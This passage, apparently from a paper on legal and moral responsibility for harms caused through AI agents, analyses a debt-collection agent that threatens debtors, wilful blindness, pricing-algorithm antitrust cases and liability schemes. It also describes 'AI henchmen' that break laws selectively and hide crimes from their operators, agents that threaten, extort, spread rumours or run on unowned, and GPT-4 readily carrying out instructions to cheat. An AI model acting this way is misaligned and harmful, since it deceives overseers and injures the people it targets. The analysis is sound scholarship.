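Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a universe where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible.

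These arguments are about Ernie and Plum, but an operator is more like Diana or the neuroscientists. Suppose Diana designed Ernie to commit a murder. If Ernie is not responsible, he is like the five-year-old who gave the baby laudanum, and Diana has committed murder through an innocent agent. If Ernie is responsible, he is like Omar, and Diana is to blame along with him. Mele and Blomberg both think Diana would be responsible. We can therefore blame someone who designed an agent to do harm without deciding whether the agent is responsible.

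The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias disagree. They hold that someone is responsible for a result only if her behaviour is its most robust cause, roughly the one that would still have produced it if circumstances had been somewhat different. Blomberg points out that, on this theory, Diana would not be responsible in Mele's original story. Her plan depends on thirty years of events going exactly as she calculated, whereas Ernie's intention is a much more robust cause of what he does.

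Blomberg replies that Diana doesn't need a plan that could survive a change in circumstances, because she knows that the circumstances won't change. Someone who kills with an absurdly complicated contraption is still a murderer if it works as he intended. This seems right, but real designers don't have that knowledge. If their plan works only when everything goes exactly right, they can hardly foresee that it will work, so they may be less responsible.

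A sceptic could apply Pereboom's argument to the neuroscientists, since earlier events also shaped them. If the argument works, nobody deserves blame for anything, including harm they do with their own hands, so it gives no special excuse to people who act through others. In experiments, Murray and Lombrozo found that people hold someone less responsible if another person has manipulated him. But even if being manipulated excuses Plum, that is no reason to excuse the neuroscientists who manipulated him.

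Diana resembles a developer more than an operator, because a firm that buys an agent has not built it. But the firm chooses the agent's target and instructions. In the expected version of the debt-collector case, the firm also knows from trials what that target and those instructions will lead to. Diana is responsible because she had the same sort of knowledge and acted on it.

### Doing harm and enabling it

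Even so, many people feel that doing harm is worse than enabling someone else to do it. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal seems to have behaved worse. Bazargan-Forward quotes Kadish, who admits that the source of this feeling is "a bit mysterious".

Bazargan-Forward suggests that the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the people whose property he damages, because he uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and so makes the worker answerable for the damage. If the worker had instead left the brake off and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, nobody would have wronged the worker.

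This may explain why the vandal's conduct is worse than the worker's, but Bazargan-Forward acknowledges that it does not make the worker's conduct any better. It also applies only when the person who enabled the harm did not want it. For example, a firm that hoped its agent would threaten debtors has no grounds to object that the agent misused its telephone to threaten them.

The distinction between doing and enabling probably helps developers more than operators. A company that sells a general-purpose agent supplies a tool and lets its customers decide what to use it for, while an operator such as the debt collector supplies both the tool and its purpose.

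### Leaving other people to choose

A better reason for treating intermediaries differently is respect for other people's choices. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) imagines a man who is ill in bed and needs papers from his employer's safe. He gives a career burglar the combination to fetch them, knowing the burglar may use it again, and the burglar later returns and steals the cash. The law does not usually treat the sick man as an accomplice, because he did not intend the theft, even though it often punishes people who recklessly cause harm themselves.

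Kadish concludes that the difference comes mainly from an ethic of individualism, the belief that people should be free to act within the law without worrying about the wrongs others may go on to commit. He calls this ethic deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic", meaning hard to justify. It has some appeal, because if we had to prevent every misuse of what we lend or tell people, we would have to spy on our friends and treat other adults as untrustworthy.

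An ethic that protects people from having to police one another gives an operator no reason to leave its own AI system unsupervised. A debt collector, for example, can read its AI agent's transcripts without insulting anyone, and on the usual view of AI systems, turning the agent off doesn't violate anyone's right to choose.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also emphasises the intermediary's choice, using Promise Theory, which models a system as independent parts that can make promises only about their own behaviour. Under its *Downstream Principle*, whoever receives something has the final choice. For example, the person who throws a ball does not decide whether someone else catches it. On its own, this principle might seem to favour the debt collector, since the agent receives the firm's instructions and then decides what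 to say. But Burgess still holds that an AI agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for it. That seems right because the owner chose to run the agent, even though the owner did not make the last choice.

### Uncertainty about what the other will do

Someone who acts through another person often takes a smaller risk of causing harm. Suppose your act makes it 50% likely that another person will do something that has a 50% chance of hurting somebody. You have created a 25% risk, and he creates a 50% risk if he goes ahead. Other things being equal, taking the smaller risk is less bad.

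A person who acts through another can take a greater risk of causing harm than the one who acts directly, as an example adapted from Bazargan-Forward shows. Someone offers to pay for a beating. There is a 95% chance that a skilled thug will accept, and he succeeds 95% of the time. There is a 5% chance that a bungler will accept instead, and he succeeds only 5% of the time. The bungler accepts and happens to succeed. The person who made the offer took a risk of about 90% that the beating would happen, whereas the bungler took a risk of only 5%.

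Kadish doubts that human choices are too unpredictable for us to hold someone responsible for influencing them. As Kadish writes, "People aren't all that unpredictable." Like the brewer whose bottles sometimes burst, an operator may be unsure whether harm will occur in any one case but almost certain that it will occur in some. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a threat on any call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one threat in 10,000 calls is about 99.995%.

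### Putting a number on responsibility

In their account of causal responsibility, Rubel and colleagues set aside cases in which an event has more causes than it needed. An operator with many agents can easily produce such cases. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure each cause's part in such an event.

Their measure scores an act's responsibility for a harm from 0 to 1. An act scores 1 if the harm would not have happened without it. If the harm would have happened anyway, we count the fewest other things that would have to change for the harm to depend on the act. If that number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). An act that was not a cause scores 0.

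For example, if a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result. Each voter therefore scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

Suppose a firm launches ten agents to frighten one debtor into paying. All ten threaten her, and any one threat would have been enough. For one agent's threat to make the difference, the other nine would have had to stay silent, so *k* is 9 and each agent scores 1/10. Without the launch there would have been no threats, so *k* is 0 for the firm and it scores 1. If the firm launched a thousand agents, each would score 1/1,000 and the firm would still score 1. An operator therefore cannot reduce its score by spreading the work over more agents. The scores in the ten-agent example add up to 2, so this measure does not divide a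 fixed amount of responsibility between the firm and its agents.

The agents' score of 1/10 depends on which alternatives we allow. If we imagine that the firm never launched anything but one agent somehow made its threat anyway, that single change would keep the other nine from making theirs, so *k* would be 1 and the agent would score 1/2. Chockler and Halpern consider a version of their definition that excludes unreasonable alternatives, and an agent that runs without anyone launching it is surely unreasonable. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) also considers a definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. The firm scores 1 whether or not we allow that unreasonable alternative.

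The measure assigns each firm less responsibility when several firms act. If ten firms each send one agent to threaten the same debtor, and any one threat would have been enough, each firm scores 1/10. Yet each has done what a lone firm would have done, with the same knowledge and intentions. If Zimmerman is right, no firm is less to blame because the other nine also acted. Chockler and Halpern themselves note that, under a standard principle of American civil law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

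The basic measure also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another leaves 100 pounds, and the porch collapses under the total. Both people get the same score, though we may think the first is more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights to account for this.

More importantly for morality, the measure leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done. A firm would score 1 whether it launched its agents to terrorise the debtor or to send polite reminders, if the agents made the same threats.

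Chockler and Halpern account for people's beliefs with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*. This is a person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

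Suppose that before launching its ten agents, the debt collector thinks there is a 30% chance they will threaten the debtor. Its responsibility would be 1 if they did and 0 if they did not, so its degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3. If trials had convinced it that the chance was 90%, its degree of blame would be 0.9. The degree of blame still does not depend on whether the firm wanted the threats.

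A firm that had convinced itself there was no chance of a threat would have a degree of blame of 0, even if it had done so by not reading its transcripts. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we use what he believed, but high if we use what he would have believed after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. They leave it to a court to decide which beliefs to use. For a firm that avoided reading its transcripts, that decision could raise its degree of blame from 0 to nearly 1.

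## What the operator must have known or intended

Most serious crimes have a mental element, meaning the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended the harm, knew about it or at least ignored a risk of it. An operator found to have caused harm may still be acquitted if the prosecution cannot prove this element. Acting through an AI system probably helps an operator most here, because the system can replace the person whose guilt would have been easiest to prove.

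### The missing employee

Suppose a human collector phones the woman and knowingly lies that the police will arrest her on Friday. Under American federal law, the firm can be guilty of the collector's crime, because courts attribute to a company what its employees intend while doing their jobs for its benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments.

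Now suppose the firm has replaced the collector with an AI agent. If the agent has no intentions that the law recognises, a court has no intention to attribute to the firm. The prosecutor must then look for a guilty mind among the people who bought the agent and set its target, none of whom spoke to the woman.

The firm gains less from this where courts attribute only the intentions of high-level officials to a company, a second method of convicting companies that Mukherjee and Chang mention. A junior collector's intentions never counted under that method, so replacing the collector with software changes little. The firm also gains less in a civil claim under the US Act on debt collection, because the woman need not prove that the firm meant to threaten her. It gains most if the charge is fraud or extortion.

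### Four degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code recognises four degrees of fault. A person *intends* a result (the Code's word is "purposely") if his conscious object is to bring it about. He causes it *knowingly* if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it. He is *reckless* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligent* if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Under the Code, both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. A civil claim for negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care.

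In the debt-collector case, the four versions compare roughly as follows:

| Version | Intention | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected | Only if the firm was relying on threats | Yes, if trials made threats practically certain | Yes | Yes |
| Unexamined | No | Only through wilful blindness | Yes | Yes |
| Unforeseen | No | No | No | No, if the testing was careful |

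People intend the means they choose as well as the end. If the firm that expected threats set the target because threats would meet it, the firm intended the threats, even if it would have preferred to get the money without them. If it merely put up with the threats, it acted knowingly. The distinction between intention and knowledge matters less in England, where the House of Lords held in *R v Woollin* (1998) that a jury may find intention if the defendant knew that a result was virtually certain.

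If trials show one threat in every thousand calls, it is less clear that the firm knowingly threatened this woman, rather than just someone. The builders of a long tunnel can be practically certain that someone will die during the work, and nobody accuses them of knowingly killing him. But the builders have a good reason to dig the tunnel and they try to prevent deaths, whereas the firm has no good reason to accept the threats. Still, a prosecutor would do better to charge recklessness if the offence allows it, because a firm that has seen the figures and carries on has plainly disregarded the risk.

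### Wilful blindness

The firm that left its transcripts unread was reckless, because it suspected the threats and let the calls continue. But some offences require knowledge, and the firm will say it had none. Courts answer this with the doctrine of wilful blindness.

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, if an offence requires knowledge of a fact, a person has that knowledge when he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes that the fact does not exist. He need not have done anything to avoid finding out.

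The US Supreme Court added that requirement in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, wanted to make deep fryers for an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no problem, and SEB later sued.

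The court held that Pentalpha could be liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew that their actions infringed a patent, and that wilful blindness counted as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. It had copied a fryer sold abroad, which its chief executive knew would carry no American patent markings, and he could not explain why the company had not told the lawyer about the copying. An operator that hires an outside tester to check its agent, but withholds the complaints it has received, does much the same.

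Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought that wilful blindness was not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a statute by treating it as knowledge. That is a fair objection to the label, but a person who deliberately avoids finding out seems about as blameworthy as one who knows, and courts that excused him would reward him for it.

### Bare goals, skipped tests and deleted logs

Suppose the firm tells its agent only to recover 40% of the debts by the end of the month. Like the request for a market report in Mukherjee and Chang's example, the target alone does not show what the firm believed about how the agent would meet it. If a manager had already seen the agent threaten people to meet such a target, she was aware of a high probability that it would do so again, which is enough under the Model Penal Code. It may not be enough under *Global-Tech*, because a vague instruction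 doesn't stop anyone from finding out what the agent does. It is a way to avoid giving an order, not a way to avoid knowledge. (Experimenters have found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal.)

A firm that skips testing because it is in a hurry is careless, and may be reckless if it knows that agents often exceed their instructions, but it is probably not wilfully blind. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a landlord who had let a house to gamblers, because there was no evidence that he had acted to avoid learning what they used it for. Judge Richard Posner distinguished such avoidance from mere carelessness. A firm that hears two threats on the first day of trials and cancels the rest is wilfully blind, because it has acted to avoid learning more.

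Deleting logs can be innocent too, as when a firm deletes recordings after thirty days to protect debtors' privacy. But if the firm receives its first complaint and then cuts that period to one day, it has taken a deliberate step to avoid learning what the agent says. If it deletes recordings to keep them from someone who is likely to sue, an American federal court may also tell the jury to presume that the recordings were unfavourable to the firm.

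AI agents make this kind of ignorance harder to explain. There is no record of what a human collector says on a call unless somebody makes one, but an agent usually produces a written record as it works, so a firm that has no record has often had to get rid of it.

The doctrine applies only where there is actual suspicion. A firm could send complaints to an outside company and leave the details out of summaries, so that nobody with authority hears enough to suspect anything in particular. If a prosecutor cannot show why the firm did this, she may prove only carelessness.

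### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI agent might make these arrangements for its operator. An AI henchman, their term for an agent that puts its user's interests above the law, would be selective about which laws it broke. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because he would lose far more by being stopped than he could gain by speeding, and a henchman would reason the same way. It would be less impulsive than most human criminals, it would not testify against its boss for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable.

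An AI agent might also hide its crimes from the person it works for, so that the person could plausibly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to middle managers who break the law to meet their superiors' targets and keep quiet to protect those superiors. They expect some people to want such agents, since every legal limit on an agent reduces what it can do for its user.

In the main private-sector example, set in 2028, a criminal gang tells an AI agent to find people in an online chat group who have just made money from cryptocurrency and extort it from them. The agent makes fake compromising pictures of a 16-year-old boy and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90% of his cryptocurrency, which he does. The gang clearly intended the extortion, so the police would only have to find the gang.

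The harder case is an operator who tells an agent to "make me money from cryptocurrency" and never learns how it does so. If he chose that agent because its makers advertised that it would keep its methods secret, and he strongly suspected that the secrecy was meant to hide crimes, he has probably met both of the *Global-Tech* conditions for willful blindness. If he suspected nothing, he has no guilty knowledge. The agent cannot be guilty either, although a human assistant who hid the same crimes from him would be.

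O'Keefe and colleagues were describing agents they expected companies to build, not agents they had observed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins its models carried out in 2026. But an agent could hide things from its operator without being hostile to him, simply because it had worked out that he is safer not knowing.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, worry more about governments than about private operators. They think the police and civil lawsuits can do a good deal to restrain private operators. But governments and their officials have broad immunity from lawsuits. In one of their examples, AI agents at the US tax authority choose the president's political opponents for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision to do so. A taxpayer who claims that officials punished her for her opinions normally has to prove their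 motive, and here she would have no evidence of it.

An agent can protect its operator by staying silent only where liability depends on what the operator knew. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if operators had to pay for harm regardless of what they knew or intended, a loyal AI henchman would have a reason to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace. Such a rule might therefore improve the conduct of even an unscrupulous agent.

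### Fixing prices without talking

Courts have already faced this problem, mainly in price-fixing cases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who charge the same high price break this law only if they have agreed on that price. Two petrol stations on opposite corners may lawfully watch each other's signs and match prices, because each decides alone. Forbidding this would be hard, since a station can hardly set a sensible price while ignoring the one across the road.

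The need for an agreement works like a mental element, though it is not strictly one. In 1984, the Supreme Court described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", so a court must ask what the competitors understood about each other's plans.

Competitors who agree to fix prices are just as liable when they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices. He and other sellers had agreed what to charge and then used pricing programs to carry out the agreement. A case is harder to prove against competitors who never speak to one another but all buy the same pricing software.

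An older case shows what a prosecutor has to find. In the 1930s, the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors did as he asked. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with one another, although nobody could show that they had discussed it. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that it would work only if they joined in. If the manager had written to each distributor separately and mentioned no one else, the inference would have been much weaker. A software company that sells to competitors could be in the manager's position.

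### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to US landlords. The government sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential information from competing landlords, including rental applications, new leases and renewal offers. They also had "guardrails", rules that could override the normal calculation and tended to push rents above what competition would have produced. Landlords who used the software met at RealPage's events and discussed their pricing.

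The government alleged that the landlords had agreed to share this information and to use software that aligned their prices. Each landlord had signed its own contract with RealPage, so there was no single agreement to cite, and the government relied on what the landlords knew. It alleged that they and RealPage understood that the software was designed to align prices, and that they had described its effect with a version of the saying "a rising tide lifts all boats."

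A landlord that thought it was buying a better way to forecast demand would have a much stronger defence. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential information with another. The law firm Davis Polk reports that courts disagree about whether using shared pricing software is automatically unlawful or a judge must first weigh its effects on competition. An important question in these cases has been whether the software used competitors' information.

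The RealPage cases have mostly ended in settlements. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a judge had approved the deal by May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train it on such data only if the data is at least a year old and does not come from current leases. A monitor will oversee RealPage for three years. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the parties agreed to it without a trial and that it is not an admission by anyone. In July the Department of Justice (2026) filed a proposed judgment against one of the landlords, Willow Bridge. A group of states is still pursuing its own claims and argues that the federal deal did not end them, according to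 Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the settling defendants deny any wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who was right. The settlements leave open whether landlords who share pricing software have made an agreement.

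### State laws on pricing software

Some states have legislated without waiting for this question to be settled. Since January 2026, Connecticut has banned landlords from setting rents with software that processes competitors' unpublished data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. The ban doesn't require proof of what one landlord understood about another. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a company and $100,000 for an individual (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

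California's law, which took effect on the same day, covers every industry but changes less. It bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract or conspiracy to restrain trade. A plaintiff therefore still has to show an agreement, although the law makes it easier to start a case. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes such software to coerce another person into adopting the software's prices. Greenberg Traurig notes that the law does not define coercion. New Jersey has passed a law on rent-setting algorithms that takes effect in July 2027.

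In December 2025, New York became the first state to ban landlords from setting rents with pricing algorithms, according to Multifamily Dive. RealPage argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech. A federal judge found the company "marginally" likely to win on this point and temporarily blocked the law, Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports. The order covers only part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, and the state has asked the court to withdraw the order. If RealPage eventually wins, other states may find it harder to ban this kind of software without proof of an agreement.

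The California and Connecticut laws would also not cover pricing programs that learn by themselves to keep prices high. California's definition covers a method that two or more people use, and Connecticut's covers the use of unpublished data. Two sellers who each ran their own program on publicly available prices would fall outside both, even if each had bought the program hoping it would learn to keep prices high.

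### Judging conduct instead of intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a more general solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that if liability depends on intention and AI systems have none, people could escape liability by using them. They therefore think the law should judge what AI systems do by objective standards, and hold the people and organisations behind them to those standards. The law could require reasonable care, or presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Hallevy's model for harm that nobody intended similarly depends on what the operator should have foreseen.

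Requiring reasonable care seems right in claims for compensation. A debt collector that must train and supervise its human staff should not be allowed to take less care when it replaces them with an AI system. Presuming intent is more dangerous in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The jury might have taken this to mean that the prosecution did not have to prove intent. The prosecution should also have to prove intent when an operator is accused of a serious crime that requires it.

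In the United States, a public figure who sues a journalist for defamation must prove that the journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule exists so that people will not be afraid to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that the rule should not protect what a program writes, because a program cannot be afraid. But fear of a lawsuit might lead the program's operator to switch off a useful system. The New York injunction suggests that some judges will treat a program's output as speech that deserves protection.

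### Treating the agent as an employee

Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. If this rule applied to AI agents, the debt collector would have to pay in all four versions, provided the threat was a civil wrong. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* recommends building on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and adapting it case by case, because nobody can foresee enough to design a complete scheme.

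As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent, but a court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. This test works for an agent that drives carelessly, because carelessness depends on conduct. It works less well for deceit, which requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. The court would have to find a substitute for the agent's state of mind, perhaps in its recorded reasoning.

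Employers are not usually liable for harm caused by independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply the test that separates contractors from employees, which depends on control, to cases in which a person and an AI system plan a task together. This could give operators a reason to supervise their agents less, since having control would make them liable.

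Roman law avoided part of this problem in its rules on slaves who did business for their masters. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. If he had only given the slave a fund to manage, he was liable only up to its value. A similar rule would treat the firm that ordered threats more harshly than the firm that did not foresee them, but it would also let an operator limit its losses by keeping the fund small.

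### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The woman would not need to see the firm's transcripts or prove what its managers suspected, and the firm would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention one existing form of strict liability, which covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the current American *Restatement of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. Automated phone calls hardly fit this description, and AI agents are becoming more common, so a legislature would probably have to create a new rule.

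The main objection is that strict liability treats careful and careless firms alike. This is tolerable if the firm only has to compensate the woman, since one of them has to bear the loss and the firm chose to make the calls. It is much less tolerable if the firm is convicted of a crime, because the public will take the conviction to mean that the firm did something wrong. Strict liability might also end some useful services. For example, a charity that uses an agent to give tenants free advice cannot raise its prices to cover the cost of an occasional mistake.

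### Failing to prevent harm

Offences of failing to prevent wrongdoing fall between negligence and strict liability. A firm charged with one can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the wrongdoing. This defence suits the debt-collector case, because the firm that tested its agent carefully would be acquitted, while the firm that didn't read its agent's transcripts would be convicted.

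Britain's existing offences would not do this without amendment. The offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, applies to large organisations when an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud. An AI agent is not a person and cannot commit fraud, so if it gives customers false information without anyone's knowledge, the company has not failed to prevent a fraud. To cover such cases, Parliament would have to define the wrong by what the system did.

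Critics of these offences doubt that they reach the right companies. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery, although the firm had reported the bribes itself. It was no longer trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty. A large company can afford lawyers to write procedures that look reasonable, while a small one may have only common sense and good intentions. So prosecutors and courts would need to look at what a company's staff actually did when the agent misbehaved.

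### The law of dogs

The Berkman Klein Center's scheme compares AI agents to animals instead of employees, classing them as Pomeranians, pit bulls or wolves. Weinstock explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that it sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how domesticated they are, meaning how far somebody controls them and can answer for them. An ownerless agent that can empty strangers' cryptocurrency wallets, for instance, is a wolf.

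The scheme's fourth class, foxes, is also ownerless but less dangerous. Weinstock's example is an agent that offered code to a software project and spread false rumours about the person who rejected it. Farrar gives another, an openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed, so no single organisation is responsible for every version. Its creator could still be liable for deliberately releasing something malicious or for extreme carelessness.

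Under the scheme, a bank's website could refuse entry to any agent that didn't identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Access to money would make an agent more dangerous, so a debt-collection agent that could take payments from debtors' accounts would need stricter rules than one that could only write letters.

The Berkman Klein scheme does not remove the mental element as completely as it may seem to, because the law of dogs has one too. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner was strictly liable for a bite only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. If that rule applied to AI agents, a debt collector could avoid liability by not reading complaints about its agent. California has dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites, so owners there must pay whether or not they knew. The scheme would have to specify whether an AI agent's operator is liable without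 such knowledge.

Weinstock has also been studying the *Charter of the Forest*, a medieval English law that suggests another approach. Under the 1217 version, royal officers inspected dogs in the king's forests every three years to check that their owners had cut the claws on one forefoot, which stopped the dogs from chasing deer. An owner whose dog still had its claws paid three shillings, whether or not the dog had chased anything. A regulator could similarly fine a firm for running a collection agent without the required safeguards, before the agent had threatened anyone and regardless of what the firm intended.

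The weakest part of the scheme is ownership. A dog's owner cannot make it a wild animal by abandoning it, but an operator might be able to leave an AI agent effectively ownerless that way. Weinstock describes agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them, and compares them to stray dogs. An operator that wanted to avoid answering for an agent could rent a server anonymously, start the agent and discard the password. A law could provide that whoever starts an agent remains its owner until somebody else accepts responsibility for it or it stops running. Investigators would still have to find that person, who could not then argue that the agent had no owner or belonged to nobody because it had been abandoned.

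## How delegation to machines changes conduct and blame

The rules on knowledge and intent matter most if some people use machines to do what they would not do themselves. Experimenters have studied whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them, and whether others then blame them less. People might cheat more without being blamed less, since they may feel less guilty about cheating through a machine even if nobody else excuses them.

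### Cheating by rule, example and dial

The fullest evidence on cheating comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

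In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each number. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so a 1 earned one cent and a 6 earned six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a person who reported honestly earned 35 cents and a person who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. The first group reported the rolls themselves, while the others instructed a simple program to report for them. The second group wrote a rule for every number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 3. The third chose one of three sets of training data: one with only honest reports, one with some inflated reports and one with only sixes. The fourth set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people did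 the same task, but those offered a program could decline it and report the rolls themselves. About half of those offered the program used it, and the table counts only them and the people who weren't offered one.

| Who reported, and how | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| A program given explicit rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
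| A program given training data | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly people had to state the lie. People who wrote rules had to specify each false number, while people who turned the dial could ask for profit and leave the rest to the program. But the program could raise profit only by misreporting the rolls, so people who turned the dial can hardly have misunderstood what they were asking for.

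The 15% figure makes the dial look slightly worse than it was, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even if it was only one notch away. The main results still held when they compared the numbers that people or programs reported.

The researchers had not expected honesty to fall among people who wrote explicit rules. Vagueness cannot explain this, because these people had to write down the lie. Perhaps it is easier to write a lie once, before any die has rolled, than to tell it repeatedly. The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but this did not happen. People cheated when they had the chance, but they don't seem to have chosen the program in order to cheat.

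In debt collection, the closest equivalent to the dial is a recovery target. A manager who would never write "threaten her with arrest" might raise the target from 30% to 40% without much discomfort, even after seeing in trials that the agent meets it by making such threats.

### Asking in words, and who obeys

People usually instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language, as they would an employee. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting the die rolls, one set for a human and one for a chatbot. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

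A fourth study analysed the instructions of 695 people in a tax game. They earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a human to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%, a statistically significant but small difference. So there is good evidence that people will have a machine cheat when they would not do it themselves, but much weaker evidence that they ask a machine to cheat more than they ask another person to.

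Machines and people differed more in how they responded to the instructions. The researchers gave the die-roll instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and paid the people a bonus for doing what the writer had wanted. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax game, where 869 people carried out the instructions, the figures were 26% and 61%.

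The working-paper version by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) breaks down the results of the tax game. When told to declare no income, people and GPT-4 declared all of it equally often, in 35% of cases. But people complied only partly, declaring some of the income, in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4. An employee whose manager tells him to frighten a debtor may similarly mumble something about consequences and hang up. A firm that replaces him with an AI agent may lose that restraint as well as the occasional refusal.

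### Guardrails

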